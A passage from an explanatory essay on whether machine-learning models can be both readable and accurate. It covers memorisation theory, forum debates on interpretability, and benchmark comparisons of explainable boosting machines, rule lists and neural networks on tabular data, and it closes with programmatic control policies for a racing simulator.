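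Legg also proved that one small, fixed predictor learns every sequence that some program can generate fast enough to reach the nth digit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. After seeing n digits, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and uses the first one whose output matches those digits to predict the next. Because 2ⁿ steps is a generous limit, only sequences that are practically impossible to compute force a predictor to be complex.

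However, the small predictor is far too slow to use. After 100 digits, it would need about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps to make its next guess. Legg notes that his main theorem also holds for measures of complexity that include running time, since flipping a digit takes almost no computation. A predictor that is both short and fast therefore fails on some sequence that a program about as short and fast can generate, but this is still only a worst case.

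Another reason the theorem doesn't settle how large a trained network has to be is that it concerns the complexity a predictor has before it sees any data. Legg points out that in the hard cases the extra complexity must be information that nobody could learn by observing the sequence. But a language model gets most of its information from text. Karpathy's *microgpt.py* (2026) contains the complete algorithm for training and running a small GPT, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, in one file of plain Python. The same algorithm could in principle train a model on a large part of the internet, and that model would contain far more information than the file.

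In an August 2025 discussion on LessWrong, an online forum where people debate AI risk, one participant cited Legg for the claim that a learner can predict a complex sequence only if it is as complex as the sequence. The program for repeating blocks shows that this is false of the learner's code. The claim is closer to true of the learner's memory, because that program has to store the million digits of the block before it can repeat them.

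### Storing rare cases

The question of how much a model must store to be accurate concerns finite data and average error, so it is closer to ordinary machine learning than Legg's question is. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) starts from the puzzling observation that neural networks often fit 95% to 100% of their training cases but get only 50% to 80% of new cases right. They must therefore be memorising many individual cases, including outliers and wrong labels, and classical theory treats such memorisation as a mistake.

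Feldman defines memorisation by comparing training runs with and without the case in question:

memorisation = P(right label when the case is in the training data) − P(right label when it is not)

Suppose 95% of networks trained with a certain photograph label it correctly, but only 10% of networks trained without it do. The value is then 0.85, and Feldman would count the label as memorised, since he suggests a threshold such as 0.5.

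He treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. Pictures of birds, for example, include many species, seen from different angles and against different backgrounds. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, so a training set will contain just one example of some of them. Some of these single examples are outliers that will never matter again. Others come from subpopulations that make up about 1/n of all cases, where n is the number of training cases, and will come up again. The learner cannot tell from a single example which kind it has, so it has to memorise both kinds to do well on the subpopulations that recur.

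Feldman's theorem gives the cost of not doing so:

error ≥ best possible error + τ × (expected number of single examples the model gets wrong)

Here τ is the average frequency of a subpopulation that appears exactly once in the training data. If every subpopulation is either common or extremely rare, τ is close to zero and ignoring single examples adds almost no error.

Feldman's numerical example has 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training cases. The frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the second most common subpopulation is half as frequent as the most common, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the training cases, or 8,500, are each the only one from their subpopulation. If there are ten equally common classes, a model that guessed the labels of these cases would get about 7,650 wrong. Each wrong label adds about 0.47/50,000 to the error rate, so together they would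 add about 7 percentage points. This would raise the error rate from the best possible, about 15%, to about 22%.

The theorem matters for interpretable programs because it compares a learner with the best possible algorithm of any kind. A points score that fits on an index card has no room for 8,500 exceptions, but a large file of labelled examples does. A program that gives each new case the label of the most similar stored example is fairly easy to understand, at least if people can understand how it measures similarity. The theorem assumes that nobody can work out the label of a rare case from the other cases. If a short rule predicted those labels, the program could contain the rule instead of the rare cases.

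As evidence, Feldman cites experiments with differentially private training, which guarantees that no single training case can change the model much and so prevents it from memorising individual labels. With this kind of training, Papernot and colleagues reached 98% accuracy on handwritten digits and 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. Without it, the same models reached 99.2% and 92.8%. But private training also adds random noise, so the loss of memorisation may explain only part of the difference. Feldman and Zhang later tested the theory more directly on images, and Zheng and Jiang did so on language tasks in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022). Both studies supported the theory, according to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025).

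An accurate model may even have to store details that are useless for its task. In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) constructed prediction problems and proved that every sufficiently accurate learning algorithm for them must produce a model that contains nearly all the information in many of its training examples. In a plain-language account, *What must machine learning models memorize?*, they add that much of this information is irrelevant to the task.

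For example, suppose a learner has seen one picture of a rare bird. Only the shape of the beak may matter for recognising the species, but the learner cannot tell that from one picture, so it also has to keep the plumage, the branch and the light. On such a problem, a readable program as accurate as the best network would contain many useless details, and a reader could not tell which they were. According to the survey, it is unclear how far results from such constructed problems apply to typical data sets.

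### A billion facts

Simple counting also puts a limit on the size of any program that knows a lot. Suppose that a program must know a billion facts, each of which picks out one of about a million possibilities, such as the town where a person was born. Choosing among a million possibilities takes 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. If none of the facts can be worked out from the others, the program needs

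1,000,000,000 × 20 bits = 20 billion bits = 2.5 gigabytes

This holds in any programming language. There are 2 to the power of 20 billion ways to fill in the table of facts, and each needs a different program. Fewer than 2ᵏ programs are shorter than k bits, so there are too few short programs to cover every possible table. The same limit applies to neural networks. A network that could store two bits of facts in each weight would need ten billion weights for this table.

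Real facts are partly predictable, which reduces the space needed to store them. For example, most people were born in the country where they live, so a good program could store that rule and the exceptions. A program can also leave out facts and accept more errors. But neither method would shrink a program with broad knowledge enough to fit on an index card.

A large program can still be readable, though. An encyclopaedia is too long for anyone to memorise, but a reader can understand one article without reading the rest. Writing facts in plain English takes more space. "Penguins live in Antarctica" takes 27 bytes, so a billion sentences of that length would take 27 gigabytes instead of 2.5, which still fits on a phone. In philosophy, Erasmus and Brunet (2022) defend the principle that adding complexity to an explanation does not make the phenomenon less explainable. This seems right for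 a table of separate facts, but a person may still need a long time to follow an explanation in which thousands of parts affect each other.

### Learning algorithm, format and content

The forum debate is about whether a program could hold this much knowledge in a form that people can read. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long objected that neural networks are inscrutable. In a comment on *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025), a post by Cole Wyeth, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes asked what the alternative could be. If the source code contained facts such as "tires are usually black", he argued, it would end up enormous and inscrutable, because the world is complicated. If it didn't, the code would have to define an algorithm that learns such facts for itself. That algorithm might be simple and clear,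 but so was the learning algorithm that produced GPT-3, and Yudkowsky counts GPT-3 as inscrutable.

Three parts of such a system can be readable. The learning algorithm is readable if people can follow it, as they can follow Karpathy's file. The format is readable if people know how the system stores and uses what it has learned, for example that each concept is a record with certain fields. The content is readable if people can find what the system has learned about tyres, understand it, and predict what would happen if they changed it. In GPT-3, only the learning algorithm was readable.

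When Byrnes asked the question again in August 2025, about a 2022 tweet by Yudkowsky, several answers described systems with a readable format. One participant agreed that nobody should write facts about tyres by hand, but thought one might have hoped for a learning algorithm that stores its concepts in a known format, even if there were a billion of them. Another imagined separate modules for forming beliefs, updating them and choosing actions, so that people could prove theorems about each module even if they couldn't read the individual beliefs. Others thought only the system's goals had to be readable. A sceptic compared all these hopes to the expert systems of the 1980s, which stored knowledge as hand-written definitions and rules. Neural networks and other statistical methods later overtook those systems.

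Wyeth thinks a short algorithm for intelligence probably exists, but that it would learn and modify itself until it looked like noise. He therefore expects people to be able to read the learning algorithm but not what it learns. He calls his post intuitive speculation with scattered mathematical support. His support includes the observation that neural networks become very complicated as they learn, and Legg's theorem, which he applies to the trained model because a language model in use keeps learning from the text it is given.

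He also argues that understanding is a form of compression, and that a perfectly compressed object looks like random digits, because any remaining pattern would allow further compression. A zip file also looks like random digits, but the right software can turn it back into readable text. So knowledge is unreadable in its most compact form, but whether a system must keep it in that form depends on how much storage its users have. Trained networks are not perfectly compressed either.

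Wyeth's remaining argument uses Manuel Blum's speedup theorem, which proves that some problems have no fastest program because any program that solves them can be replaced by a much faster one. A commenter pointed out that the faster programs in the proof replace long calculations with a table of stored answers. The programs get longer because the table grows, and whether a person could read the table depends on what its entries mean.

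### Whether the difficulty comes from the subject

In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn argued that matrices, the tables that store a network's weights, have little to do with why language models are hard to understand. Any model that learns to predict all human writing has to represent nearly everything people write about, including things that never existed. 1a3orn therefore expected any learned model that predicts text as well as today's networks to be very hard to interpret at first, whatever its form.

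1a3orn also argues that general intelligence probably needs many simple connected units. Animals became intelligent by growing larger brains, and within a few years neural networks beat programs for vision, speech and translation that people had designed by hand over decades. 1a3orn considers matrices the easiest of such systems to study, because they work in step and anyone can copy them, whereas a biological brain works asynchronously and even the strength of one connection is hard to measure. Researchers have already found neurons that respond to Catholicism and altered a language model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. 1a3orn therefore claims only that a different format would not make the content much easier to read, not that the content must stay unreadable.

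One commenter agreed that no inherently readable alternative would work but objected that the structure of networks also causes difficulty, because superposition and messy internal representations make it hard even to find the units to study. 1a3orn accepted that the post had understated this. Another commenter said the subject matter sets a minimum difficulty, which better designs could come closer to. A third thought it extremely likely that some simpler model exists that predicts text as well as GPT-4, given how many possible models there are. That may be true, but 1a3orn's prediction was about models that people could realistically obtain by training.

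The most concrete reply was a thought experiment about readable content, in which a huge number of skilled programmers write a version of ChatGPT by hand in Python. This "pyGPT" would call an algebra package to answer algebra questions, and would count syllables and check rhymes to write poems. Its code would include a giant list of facts, including that penguins live in Antarctica. If someone changed "Antarctica" to "Canada", penguins would start to appear in poems about Canada. If a user then asked about the traditional diet of native Canadians, the program would say that it probably included penguin, but add that it had no documented examples.

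The list of facts in pyGPT is plausible, since 2.5 gigabytes of facts can be readable. The rest of the program is harder to imagine. To guess that people ate penguins, it must encode that people tend to eat the animals around them, that there are exceptions, and that a guess is different from a record. To write a good poem about penguins, it must encode what they suggest to a reader, which rhyme and syllable counts don't capture. Nobody has written such knowledge down as a list, and facts can be combined in far more ways than there are facts.

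*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that networks benefit from memorising rare cases partly because they can combine those cases in new ways. A table of facts with readable rules could match a network only if the rules could combine facts equally well. The commenter left open whether anyone could build pyGPT and asked whether an algorithm might generate the code, since writing it by hand would be slow.

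### Names for a billion nodes

Even a program in a familiar format can be hard to read if nobody knows what its parts stand for, as John Wentworth argued in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022). His example is a small Bayes net, a kind of causal diagram, in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, and either of these can make the pavement wet and slippery. The diagram seems easy to understand because its parts have names like "season" and "sprinkler". The calculation does not use those names, so if random strings replaced them, the program would work exactly as before, but a reader could no longer tell what its parts stood for.

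Wentworth thinks that interpreting a system means working out which things in the world its internal parts correspond to, so a readable format is not enough. A node labeled "tree" may not respond reliably to trees, and checking whether it does is as hard as checking what a neuron responds to. He even suggests that we may be lucky that neural networks are winning, because their lack of labels makes our ignorance obvious.

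Some commenters thought Wentworth went too far. They argued that a Bayes net comes with a known procedure for combining its parts into an answer. If researchers discovered that a neural network was carrying out that procedure on some large Bayes net, it would count as major progress, even if the Bayes net remained obscure. People who build a system as a Bayes net have this knowledge from the start. Wentworth partly accepted the point.

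Byrnes objected to the title. A probabilistic program that needs only five numbers for a task is easier to interpret than a neural network that needs 5,000 unlabelled ones. But if the program needs a trillion numbers and the network a quadrillion, people will understand neither. Byrnes expected this second case in any system with general intelligence.

A researcher who works on probabilistic programming, in which programs describe uncertain processes and draw conclusions from data, was more optimistic. The researcher wrote that programs found by an algorithm usually have a readable structure, because people choose the building blocks and give them meanings. For example, a system by Brenden Lake and colleagues learns handwritten characters as short programs for drawing strokes. The researcher thought readability might reduce performance in recognising low-level visual patterns, but perhaps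 not in learning how objects such as furniture are made up of parts.

Byrnes accepted the example but doubted that it would scale. A model of the whole world would have to include the colour of tyres, the etiquette of wearing white, and when to try a particular inequality in a mathematics problem. It might be a billion times more complicated than a model of handwriting. He also asked how anyone would automatically find English names for a leading physicist's mathematical intuitions. The researcher was defending a readable format, with tools to make the content readable, but Byrnes doubted that the content would stay readable in any format.

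The writer Gwern Branwen summed up the pessimistic view in a maxim: "Any model simple enough to be interpretable is too simple to be useful." Three large programs that people can read were raised in reply: the Unity game engine, which models the physical world; Pixar's RenderMan, which models how light forms images; and GLEAMviz, which simulates epidemics. Engineers can read such programs one part at a time, as they can an operating system. Byrnes agreed that the maxim was an exaggeration and proposed that a model simple enough to interpret is too simple for general intelligence.

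The three programs are good evidence that a program can be large, useful and readable. But they mostly contain general rules that scientists had already worked out, such as how objects collide or light reflects. A game engine can calculate how a tyre bounces, but an artist has to specify that the tyre is black. The programmers also named the parts as they wrote them. Wentworth's side of the discussion insisted that, for a fair comparison, a logical or probabilistic model that does what neural networks do would also have to be generated automatically, and that an algorithm doesn't give the model's parts meaningful names unless someone finds a way to make it do so.

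Asking an algorithm to produce a more readable format can also make the resulting system less capable. According to a comment on *Insofar as you've missed reality's ontology*, if designers push gently towards a readable form, the result is about as messy as before, and if they push hard, the system becomes too weak to be useful. The commenter thought a useful setting in between might exist, but this would need to be tested by experiment.

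A later commenter on Wentworth's post expects that flexible probabilistic programs will generally need about as many numbers as neural networks. The commenter thinks a readable model can have far fewer if people already understand the process well enough to restrict the model, as in a physics experiment, or if the data are so noisy that a more detailed model would reveal nothing more.

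## Comparisons on tabular data

Small readable models should do well on data that people already understand or that are very noisy, and tabular data are often both. In a table of loans, for example, each row is a borrower and each column is something a bank chose to record, such as income or missed payments. No model can predict perfectly who will repay, because the table doesn't include future illnesses and job losses.

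### Rudin's case against the trade-off

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She wrote that on well-prepared data with meaningful columns, deep networks, boosted trees and random forests often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules.

She made an exception for raw data such as pixels and sound recordings, where the choice of algorithm matters and deep learning has a large advantage. The brightness of one pixel gives almost no information about whether a photograph shows a dog, so a model has to build useful features from many pixels. In a table of loans, people have already built many of the useful features.

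Rudin cites a 2018 competition in which the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then to explain it. She and her colleagues instead entered an additive model that people could read directly, and it won a prize. She reports that interpretable models performed as well as black boxes on these data. She also thinks published comparisons exaggerate the advantage of complex models. Journals tend to reject papers that report small gains, which encourages researchers to tune their own methods carefully and the older ones badly.

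In her work on health care, criminal justice, energy and credit, Rudin had never found a high-stakes problem that needed a black-box model. She is one of the leading specialists in building readable models, so her experience is better evidence that good ones exist than that an ordinary team would find them.

### Predicting rearrest with three rules

Her best-known example is COMPAS, the commercial score for the risk of reoffending. An algorithm called CORELS produced this alternative from records from Broward County, Florida:

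1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Anyone can apply this program by hand and see its weaknesses. For example, it predicts an arrest for a 23-year-old with three prior offences but not for a 24-year-old with the same record. Rudin reports that on the Broward County data the program is as accurate as COMPAS and has similar rates of true and false positives and negatives, but she gives no percentages.

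The short list also leaves less room for data-entry errors, an advantage that accuracy tests on clean records don't measure. COMPAS requires more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If people get 1% of the entries wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error, compared with about 3% of forms that have only three entries.

However, the comparison is weak evidence about neural networks, because COMPAS isn't one. According to Rudin, experts designed it by hand from surveys, so the example shows that a very short program can match a longer, secret one. She cites two other studies for the broader claim that interpretable methods predict reoffending about as well as standard machine learning.

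### Searching for the best short model

CORELS looks for the rule list with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of each rule. With λ = 0.01, a further rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point.

There are too many possible lists to try them all, but the algorithm can rule out large groups at once. Suppose the best list so far has three rules and misclassifies 34% of cases, for a score of 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37. Another list begins with two rules that misclassify 36% of all cases. Later rules can't correct those errors, because a list stops at the first rule that applies. All lists that begin with these two rules must therefore score at least 0.36 + 0.02 = 0.38, so the algorithm can discard them. With such shortcuts, CORELS found the best possible list for the Broward County data in under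 a minute.

A similar search finds optimal sparse trees, measuring a tree's size by its number of leaves. The search is computationally hard in the worst case, but newer versions speed it up by using an opaque model to guide it toward good trees.

A search of this kind can also produce a points score like those that doctors use. Rudin shows one for the risk of arrest within three years of release. It gives one point for at least two prior arrests, another for a longer record, one for an arrest under a local ordinance and one for being aged 18 to 24, and it subtracts a point for being 40 or older. The score corresponds to a risk of

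risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score))

A 45-year-old with ten prior arrests, one of them under a local ordinance, scores 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2, for a risk of 73.1%. At 30, the same person would score 3, for a risk of 88.1%. Good whole-number points are hard to find. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months trying to build such a score by hand before the algorithm helped him.

### Explainable boosting machines

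The explainable boosting machine, or EBM, is usually the most accurate readable model in benchmarks. It is a generalised additive model that learns one curve per input, plus a few two-way tables for pairs of inputs that affect the outcome jointly. An EBM finds the shape of each curve automatically, whereas Hoadley's analysts built the intervals of their additive credit scorecard by hand.

At the start of training, every curve is flat. The algorithm measures the model's errors and fits a tiny decision tree to them using only the first input. It adds a small fraction of that tree's output to the first curve, measures the errors again, and moves on to the second input. It goes through all the inputs many times. Since each tree uses a single input, the trees for each input add up to one curve that people can plot. The algorithm then looks for the pairs of inputs that would reduce the remaining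 errors most and learns a table for each pair.

Suppose an EBM predicts the strength of concrete from its ingredients and its age. For one sample, with numbers invented for illustration, it might add these terms:

| Term | Contribution (megapascals) |
|---|---|
| Average of all samples | 36 |
| Plenty of cement | +8 |
| A lot of water | −3 |
| 28 days old | +2 |
| Cement and age together | +1 |
| Prediction | 44 |

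An engineer can check each term against what they know about concrete and see from the water curve what would happen with less water. For a yes-or-no outcome, the model adds its terms in the same way and converts the total into a probability.

Ordinary boosted trees, such as LightGBM and XGBoost, also correct their errors one small tree at a time. But each tree can split on several inputs, so their sum can't be separated into one curve per input. This makes them opaque, but it lets them represent effects that depend on three or more inputs at once, which an EBM limited to pairs of inputs can't represent exactly.

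### Why a simple model may be among the best

Rudin also gives a general reason to expect accurate, readable models to exist. If the set of near-best models, called the Rashomon set, is large and varied, it probably contains a model close to a simple one. She credits the formal version of this argument to work with Lesia Semenova and Ronald Parr, and has since stressed the role of noisy outcomes.

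Noise makes models harder to tell apart. Suppose that chance reverses each recorded outcome with probability ρ. A model that is wrong about the underlying outcome in a share e of cases will then appear to be wrong in a share

ρ + (1 − 2ρ) × e

of them. Take a complicated model that is never wrong about the underlying outcome and a simple one that is wrong 5% of the time. Without noise, their error rates are 0% and 5%. If chance reverses 30% of outcomes, they become 30% and 32%, so the gap shrinks from five points to two.

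A small data set makes the difference even harder to detect. In a test on 200 cases, these two models would disagree on about ten. In each of the ten, the recorded outcome has a 70% chance of matching the complicated model's prediction, so the simple model has a 15% chance of scoring at least as well overall. Noise also makes the complicated model harder to find, because it gives a flexible algorithm more accidental patterns to fit.

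So if users consider a two-point loss negligible, noise has brought the simple model into the Rashomon set. Noise also adds many other models, and the more varied they are, the more likely one of them is readable. Rudin suspects that large Rashomon sets are common, because very different algorithms often perform about equally well on the same data. She presents this as a theory, not a proof that every noisy problem has a simple solution.

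The argument fails when there is little noise, since the gap in the example would then stay at five points. It also weakens with more data, because a company with millions of customers can measure a two-point difference and may care about it.

A Rashomon set can also be large without being varied. The 100 hidden neurons of the small digit network can be reordered in about 10¹⁵⁸ ways without changing any output, as long as each neuron keeps its own connections. The resulting networks all compute the same function, so their number is no evidence of whether a simple alternative exists. For raw images, there may be many accurate networks but no accurate model that fits on a page.

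### Readable models against each other

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, from January 2026, compared 16 readable methods on 216 tables from the Penn Machine Learning Benchmark, a public collection of data sets. The task was to predict a number in 137 tables and to choose between two classes in the other 79. The researchers removed synthetic data, partly because many of those tables came from exact physics formulas and would have favoured methods that search for formulas. They tried up to 50 settings per method and kept the models small, for example by limiting trees to six questions in a row and EBMs to two pairs of inputs.

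EBMs ranked first at predicting numbers. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, ranked second, followed by two methods that add up curves or polynomial terms. The difference in raw accuracy between EBMs and symbolic regression was not statistically significant. Plain linear models did much worse, especially on data with strong non-linear effects. EBMs and symbolic regression also stayed near the top when the researchers left a quarter of the range of outcomes out of the training data and tested the models on that quarter.

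Symbolic regression performed worse relative to the other methods as the tables grew. Tripling its time limit on ten large tables made almost no difference. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* reports that symbolic regression's formulas stayed short however much data it had, and attributes this to the penalty for length. With plenty of data, a strong preference for simplicity can prevent a model from learning real patterns.

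The ranking was much less clear when the task was to choose between two classes. EBMs had a slight lead and naive Bayes was usually worst, but the rest were hard to rank. The researchers also failed to predict from a table's size, noise or shape which method would do best on it, so someone who wants a readable classifier has to try several.

These results also bear on Rudin's objection that Breiman underrated decision trees because his algorithm never searched for the best one. In the Penn comparison, optimal sparse trees had far fewer nodes than ordinary trees, but they were slightly less accurate and took about 100 times as long to train. Optimal trees might be more accurate than ordinary trees of the same size, but the study didn't test that.

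### Readable models against opaque ones

The Penn comparison included no opaque models, so it can't show how much performance is lost by using interpretable ones. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) ranked EBMs against tree ensembles and neural networks in *TabArena*. They went through 1,053 data sets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51 that represented real prediction tasks, had usable licences and contained between 500 and 250,000 training cases. They ran 16 kinds of model, most with 200 random settings as well as the default, and trained about 25 million models in all.

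The table below compares the models by Elo rating, a measure used in chess. Each data set counts as a match between every pair of models, and a model rated 400 points above another is expected to win ten matches for every one it loses. A random forest with default settings has a fixed rating of 1,000. The ratings shown are for versions of the models that combine several tuned settings. The last column shows how much lower, in percent, the best error on each data set was than the model's own, averaged over the data sets.

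| Model | Type | Elo | Average shortfall from the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP | neural network | 1,569 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM | boosted trees | 1,532 | 8.3% |
| EBM | readable additive model | 1,292 | 14.4% |
| Random forest | many trees that vote | 1,201 | 14.9% |
| Linear or logistic regression | readable weighted sum | 919 | 30.6% |

With a lead of 240 points, LightGBM should beat an EBM on about 80% of data sets, and the EBM should beat the random forest on about 63%. Breiman gave random forests an A+ for prediction in 2001, so by his standard a readable model now deserves the same grade, but the best opaque models have also improved.

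The EBM made 1,000 predictions in 0.2 seconds, compared with 2.6 seconds for LightGBM and 10.3 for RealMLP on the same kind of processor. It took about three times as long to train as LightGBM and a fifth as long as RealMLP. However, combining several EBMs makes the result harder to read, and with a single tuned setting the rating fell to 1,236.

Pretrained tabular networks did best on small tables. TabPFNv2, for example, is trained in advance on many other tables. Given a new table with some cases labelled, it predicts the missing labels without changing its weights. It accepts at most 10,000 training cases and 500 columns, so it could run on only 33 of the 51 data sets, but it led by a wide margin on those. This matters for Rudin's argument because simple models should have their greatest advantage on small tables. A pretrained network can be highly complex and still avoid fitting chance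 patterns in a small table, because it learned most of what it uses from other tables.

The best opaque models are still improving. *The state of Tabular Foundation Models (2026)*, an article in the machine learning newsletter Mindful Modeler, concludes that pretrained networks may now beat boosted trees. It names RealTabPFN v2.5, a later member of the same family, as the best of these networks on the same leaderboard.

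### What the average hides

An Elo rating counts narrow and heavy losses equally, so results on individual data sets are more informative. The results here come from the appendix by Erickson and colleagues. The first four data sets use AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so higher is better. The last three use the typical size of the error, so lower is better.

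| Data set | Linear model | EBM | LightGBM | RealMLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 0.780 | 0.787 | 0.796 | 0.791 |
| Credit card default | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.785 | 0.786 |
| Customers leaving a company | 0.816 | 0.924 | 0.920 | 0.927 |
| Airline passenger satisfaction | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Strength of concrete | 8.15 | 4.37 | 4.21 | 4.13 |
| Activity of drug molecules | 0.937 | 0.853 | 0.756 | 0.754 |
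| Noise from wing sections | 4.74 | 1.94 | 1.45 | 1.11 |

The EBM is practically as good as the opaque models on both credit data sets and at predicting diabetes, where it scored 0.840 against LightGBM's 0.837. But its typical error is 75% higher than RealMLP's in predicting wing noise and 19% higher in predicting the price of diamonds.

The EBM scores 0.009 lower than LightGBM on both credit risk and airline satisfaction, but the gap matters more on airline satisfaction. On credit risk, the EBM ranks 21.3% of pairs wrongly and LightGBM 20.4%, and the gap is smaller than the variation in scores between splits of the data, which was about 0.02. On airline satisfaction, the EBM ranks 1.4% of pairs wrongly and LightGBM 0.5%, so the EBM makes nearly three times as many ranking errors, and the scores had almost no variation between splits.

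This pattern roughly fits the Rashomon argument. The models perform similarly on the credit and diabetes data, where even the best ones make many mistakes, and differ more on wing noise and airline satisfaction, where accurate prediction is possible. But a few data sets can't establish the pattern, and they also differ in other ways. For instance, wing noise may depend on interactions between several physical quantities, which additive models handle badly.

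Simpler readable models can fall much further behind. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) compares a new neural network with logistic regression, single decision trees and XGBoost, using macro F1, a score that reflects both false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 1. Logistic regression scored 0.782, a decision tree 0.787 and XGBoost 0.815 at predicting from census data whether someone has a high income. At recognising phases of hand gestures from 32 numerical measurements, they scored 0.224, 0.448 and 0.638 respectively. The gesture data are also tabular, but their columns are closer to raw sensor readings than to the facts on a loan form.

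On a data set about cars, the tree scored 0.932, close to XGBoost's 0.974, while logistic regression scored only 0.358. A researcher who tried only logistic regression might have concluded that the task needed an opaque model. A researcher who tested only on credit data might make the opposite mistake and conclude that interpretability never reduces performance.

### Work done before the comparison

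A benchmark starts from a finished table, so it doesn't measure the kind of work Hoadley's analysts did. When a readable model matches a network on such a table, people have already supplied part of the knowledge the network would otherwise have had to learn. Erickson and colleagues strengthened this effect by excluding tables that other researchers had made from images, text or sound, because specialised methods might suit those data better. Their results therefore don't show whether a readable model could recognise images or write text.

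A model may be hard to read even if its columns mean something to a chemist. Neither benchmark tested whether people could follow the finished models. The Penn researchers compared model sizes only within a family, for example by counting the nodes in two kinds of tree. An EBM with eight curves and one with a thousand both count as readable in the rankings, although few people would study a thousand curves.

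However, comparisons on a fixed table don't measure one of the main advantages Rudin claims for readable models, that they help people improve the data. Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that building better features could raise accuracy and change their ranking. Rudin's example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that included free-text trouble tickets and accounts of cables dating back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Reading the models, noticing errors and false assumptions in the data, and reprocessing the records produced much larger gains.

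The corrected records would presumably have helped an opaque model too, and one project isn't enough to tell how often this happens. But Rudin reports that her team's most accurate models were sparse ones, built from the features this process produced.

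## Experiments with synthesised programs for control and algorithm design

A program that drives a car has no list of correct actions to learn from, whereas an algorithm that predicts loan repayment can check its predictions against bank records. The driving program acts many times a second, each action changes the situation it must respond to next, and a bad decision may not cause a crash until several seconds later. Engineers usually train neural networks for such tasks by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions and training makes those that lead to a high numerical reward more likely. The result is a policy, a rule that turns sensor readings into actions. Some researchers have instead used program synthesis, an automatic search for code, to find policies that people can read.

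### Imitating a network

Searching directly for a high-scoring program is difficult because a tiny edit can make a program that finishes a race hit a wall instead. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) therefore first trained a neural network and used it to guide the search. They tested this method mainly in TORCS, an open-source racing simulator, where the program read 29 sensors and controlled the steering and acceleration.

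People supplied the general shape of the program, called a sketch. It allowed if-then-else branches with a PID controller at the end of each. A PID controller is a standard engineering formula for keeping a measurement close to a target, as cruise control does with a car's speed:

action = c₁ × (current error) + c₂ × (sum of recent errors) + c₃ × (latest change in the error)

The error is the target minus the measurement. The search had to find the conditions for the branches, the sensors to use and the constants. It worked like this:

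1. Train a network by reinforcement learning, let it drive a lap, and record what it does at each moment.
2. Generate programs that fit the sketch, shortest first, and tune their constants until they act much like the network. Start from the one that earns the highest reward in the simulator.
3. Let the current program drive a lap, and record what the network would have done in every situation the program got into.
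4. Try programs with a similar structure and keep the one that best matches the network on all the recorded situations. Go back to step 3 until the reward stops rising.

Step 3 is necessary because a good driver never heads for the wall, so a recording of good driving contains no examples of how to steer away from one. Without this step, twelve hours of searching produced no program that could finish a race on either test track. The search also failed on both tracks without the sketch. Researchers have used similar kinds of imitation to extract rules from trained classifiers.

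### The program against the network

One of the programs for acceleration uses only two of the 29 sensors, engine speed (on a scale from 0 to 1) and position on the track. If the car is almost exactly on the centre line, the target engine speed is 0.44. Otherwise it is 0.40. In both cases,

acceleration = 3.97 × (target − current speed) + 0.01 × (sum of the last five errors) + 48.79 × (previous speed − current speed)

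If the car is on the centre line and its engine speed has been steady at 0.42, the formula gives 0.079 + 0.001 + 0 = 0.08, so the car accelerates gently. If the engine speed has just risen from 0.41 to 0.42, the last term becomes −0.49 and the total is about −0.41. The program eases off because the engine speed is approaching its target too fast. A person can work this out with a calculator and predict the effect of a different target, but the only explanation for the number 48.79 is that the tuning procedure found it.

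The network was faster on both tracks:

| Driver | Lap on CG-Speedway-1 (easier) | Lap on Aalborg (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 54.3 s | 109.7 s |
| Program | 61.6 s | 158.9 s |
| Program without branches | 61.6 s | 165.1 s |
| Program found without the network's help | 127.1 s | none found |

The program took 13% longer than the network on the easier track and 45% longer on the harder one. Branches made almost no difference on the easier track, where a single formula for each control was enough. The program may be slower partly because a network can learn a style of driving that no program in the sketch can copy. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a follow-up method that keeps the network from moving too far from what the programs can express.

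The program's steering also varied only about a quarter as much as the network's. When Verma and colleagues blocked its two essential sensors half of the time, the program drove 1,976 metres on the easier track before crashing, while the network drove only 21. They could also prove properties of the program, for example that if the engine speed changes by less than 0.006 in total over the last few readings, the acceleration changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. The verification tools of the time could not handle a network as large as theirs, which had three layers of 600 neurons.

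### Driving on new tracks

Verma and colleagues also tested both drivers on four tracks that neither had been trained on. The network crashed on all four, and the programs finished every time. If programs generally handled new situations better, many users would accept slower laps.

But a slow car also finds it easier to get round an unfamiliar bend. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, tested this explanation by training networks with a more cautious reward:

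reward = β × (speed along the track) − (sideways speed) − speed × (distance from the centre)

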